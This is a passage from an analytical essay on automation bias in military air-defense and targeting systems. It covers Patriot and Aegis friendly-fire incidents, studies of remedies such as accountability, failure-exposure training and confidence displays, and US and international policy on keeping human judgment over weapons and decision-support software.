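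In the later software tests, crews again made mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events did not follow the script. These tests are the closest thing to an outcome measure for any of the reforms, though a weak one. Hawley gives no error rates, so the crews might have improved a good deal and still made serious mistakes. He was also judging the Army partly by how far it had followed his own advice.

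Counting shootdowns in later wars would not settle the matter either. Suppose that without reform, Patriot units would shoot down two friendly aircraft on average in a war like that of 2003, and that reform halves the risk. If the incidents are independent, the chance of a war with no shootdown is

e⁻² ≈ 14% without reform and e⁻¹ ≈ 37% with it.

A clean record in one such war would therefore favor the reform by less than 3 to 1. An army can learn far more from exercises, where it can plant hundreds of false tracks and count how many the crews catch.

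### After *Gettysburg*

When the Navy released its *Gettysburg* investigation in December 2025, senior officers told reporters that it had spent over $55 million since the shootdown correcting faults in Aegis. According to TWZ, they also announced 15 combat training initiatives, led by the Naval Surface and Mine Warfare Development Center. One officer said the software work was still in progress.

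Fixing the software is a sensible priority because even a skeptical operator can't see a friendly reply that the ship has delayed or dropped. But spending and the number of initiatives don't show whether the reforms worked. The Navy could report how many hours a month its ships lose IFF or Link 16, before and after the fix. To test the training, an instructor could tell one junior operator during exercises that an apparent missile is a friendly jet, and record how often that operator stops the shot.

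Officials said they had taken "accountability actions" against the operators involved but would not publish them. The Navy has good reasons to protect junior sailors, but secrecy makes it harder for other crews to learn which decisions their superiors considered wrong. Public punishment has problems too, since the punishments after *Stark* may have taught officers mainly that waiting was dangerous.

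### Three remedies on trial

**Accountability.** Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, tested whether people check a machine more carefully when they have to answer for the results. They held some students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and others for their response speed or how well they tracked a moving target. Those accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors of omission and commission.

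This conflicts with Romeo and Conti's review and with the research group's own result for airline pilots. Professionals may already feel as accountable as an experimenter can make them. The more useful lesson for the military is probably that what people are held accountable for matters. The Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly and engage early, which resembles holding them accountable for speed.

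In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some saw the aid make wrong diagnoses during training, while the others only heard that it could. Those who had seen it fail later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely.

The trial supports the case for planting surprises in Patriot exercises, but it measured checking much more reliably than errors. If wrong advice misleads a quarter of untrained people, it will mislead about three in a group of 12, and a drop from three to one could easily happen by chance.

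**Displayed confidence.** McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting trust calibration and the effective use of decision aids*, gave 30 instructor pilots an aid that diagnosed icing on an aircraft. Fifteen knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other 15 also saw its confidence level at each moment. Each pilot flew 28 approaches. Pilots who saw the confidence level had significantly fewer icing-related stalls, were better at judging the aid's accuracy, and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working.

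This is the strongest of the three results here because the participants were professionals and the researchers counted how often a dangerous outcome occurred. It addresses the problem of an officer who knows a system's average accuracy but not its accuracy near a coast. But a confidence display helps only if the displayed confidence falls when the system is likely to be wrong. Petrov's computer gave its false warning the highest reliability rating, and a Patriot ghost track could have looked just as certain.

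### Too little trust

Any of these remedies could make people reject good advice. Dzindolet's students came to distrust even a reliable detector after watching it make mistakes, and a crew could react the same way to an exercise full of false tracks. Suppose that crews used to approve every missile label, and that after new training they refuse 80% of the false ones but also 5% of the real ones. The value of the training then depends on where they fight:

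| Per 100 missile labels | Heavy missile attack (1 false) | Mostly friendly sky (31 false) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful shots prevented | 0.8 | 24.8 |
| Real missiles let through | 5.0 | 3.5 |

The second column uses the share of false labels from the earlier illustration for Iraq. The same habits make a crew much safer in one war and probably more dangerous in the other. Hawley recommends building trust gradually, through experience of when the system can and cannot be relied on. That should help, but commanders still have to tell crews which kind of war they are in.

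### Policy on human judgment

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which then Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Pentagon reissued it in January 2023 with its core unchanged (Garamone, 2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (Department of Defense, *Autonomy in weapon systems*).

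The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that "appropriate" has no clear definition. Patriot's history is a reason to worry about this. Hawley writes that air defense systems had operated for roughly 20 years under a similar requirement for "positive human control." That requirement also lacked a clear definition, and in his experience it had little effect on how the Army developed or used the systems.

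The directive also excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". On a plain reading, that leaves out decision-support software such as Maven, which can recommend a target but doesn't fire at it. The directive still covers the weapon that carries out the strike, but testing that weapon would not reveal a bad target list. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole software-driven chain from detection to strike as a weapon system. This would close the gap, but it could also bring a lot of ordinary planning software under rules written for weapons.

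Outsiders can't easily tell how well the existing reviews work. Officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through them, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Congress has since passed a provision on notification when the Pentagon waives the directive's requirements (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*).

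International texts deal with automation bias more directly. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is not legally binding. It covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, and states that endorse it agree that people who use or approve military AI should have enough training to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. Drafts in the UN expert talks on lethal autonomous weapons have also included measures to reduce automation bias among operators, but those talks concern weapons, so they largely don't cover software that only nominates targets.

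A government could satisfy the declaration's training clause with a lecture, but Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions alone do not remove the bias, and Bahner's trial suggests that people need to see the machine fail. Training also doesn't give a reviewer more time. The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She argued that the person making the final decision may lack the information, the time or the ability to challenge a recommendation.

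American policy may soon change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year after that, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. Oliverio was still citing the 2023 version two weeks after that deadline, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new one by early December.

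People who know the directive disagree about how risky a quick revision would be. Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon how the new version would prevent friendly fire, according to his office, and wrote that he worried it might shorten testing or limit human judgment (Gallego 2026). Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update as a Pentagon official, was less concerned. He told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that he trusts the military to prioritize reliable weapons, though he thought Congress could usefully write human judgment into law. Horowitz is probably right that commanders want weapons that work, but the Army wanted that from Patriot too, and still took it to war in 2003 with a fault that the Army's own tests had found.

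The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill for 2027 would turn the directive's review process into law and bar the military from planning attacks with AI without appropriate human judgment. Covered systems would have to record the data and logic behind target selection. Investigators of the F/A-18 shootdown reportedly lacked such records. The bill would also create a repository of failures and near misses. The repository could do more than any of the wording about judgment, because it would include some of the errors that crews catch and nobody investigates.

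A repository depends on crews to report their mistakes, and they may hesitate to report ones that could end their careers. The bill also relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to check that systems work in realistic conditions. According to the Arms Control Association, this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. In late October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include strong safeguards in the bill.
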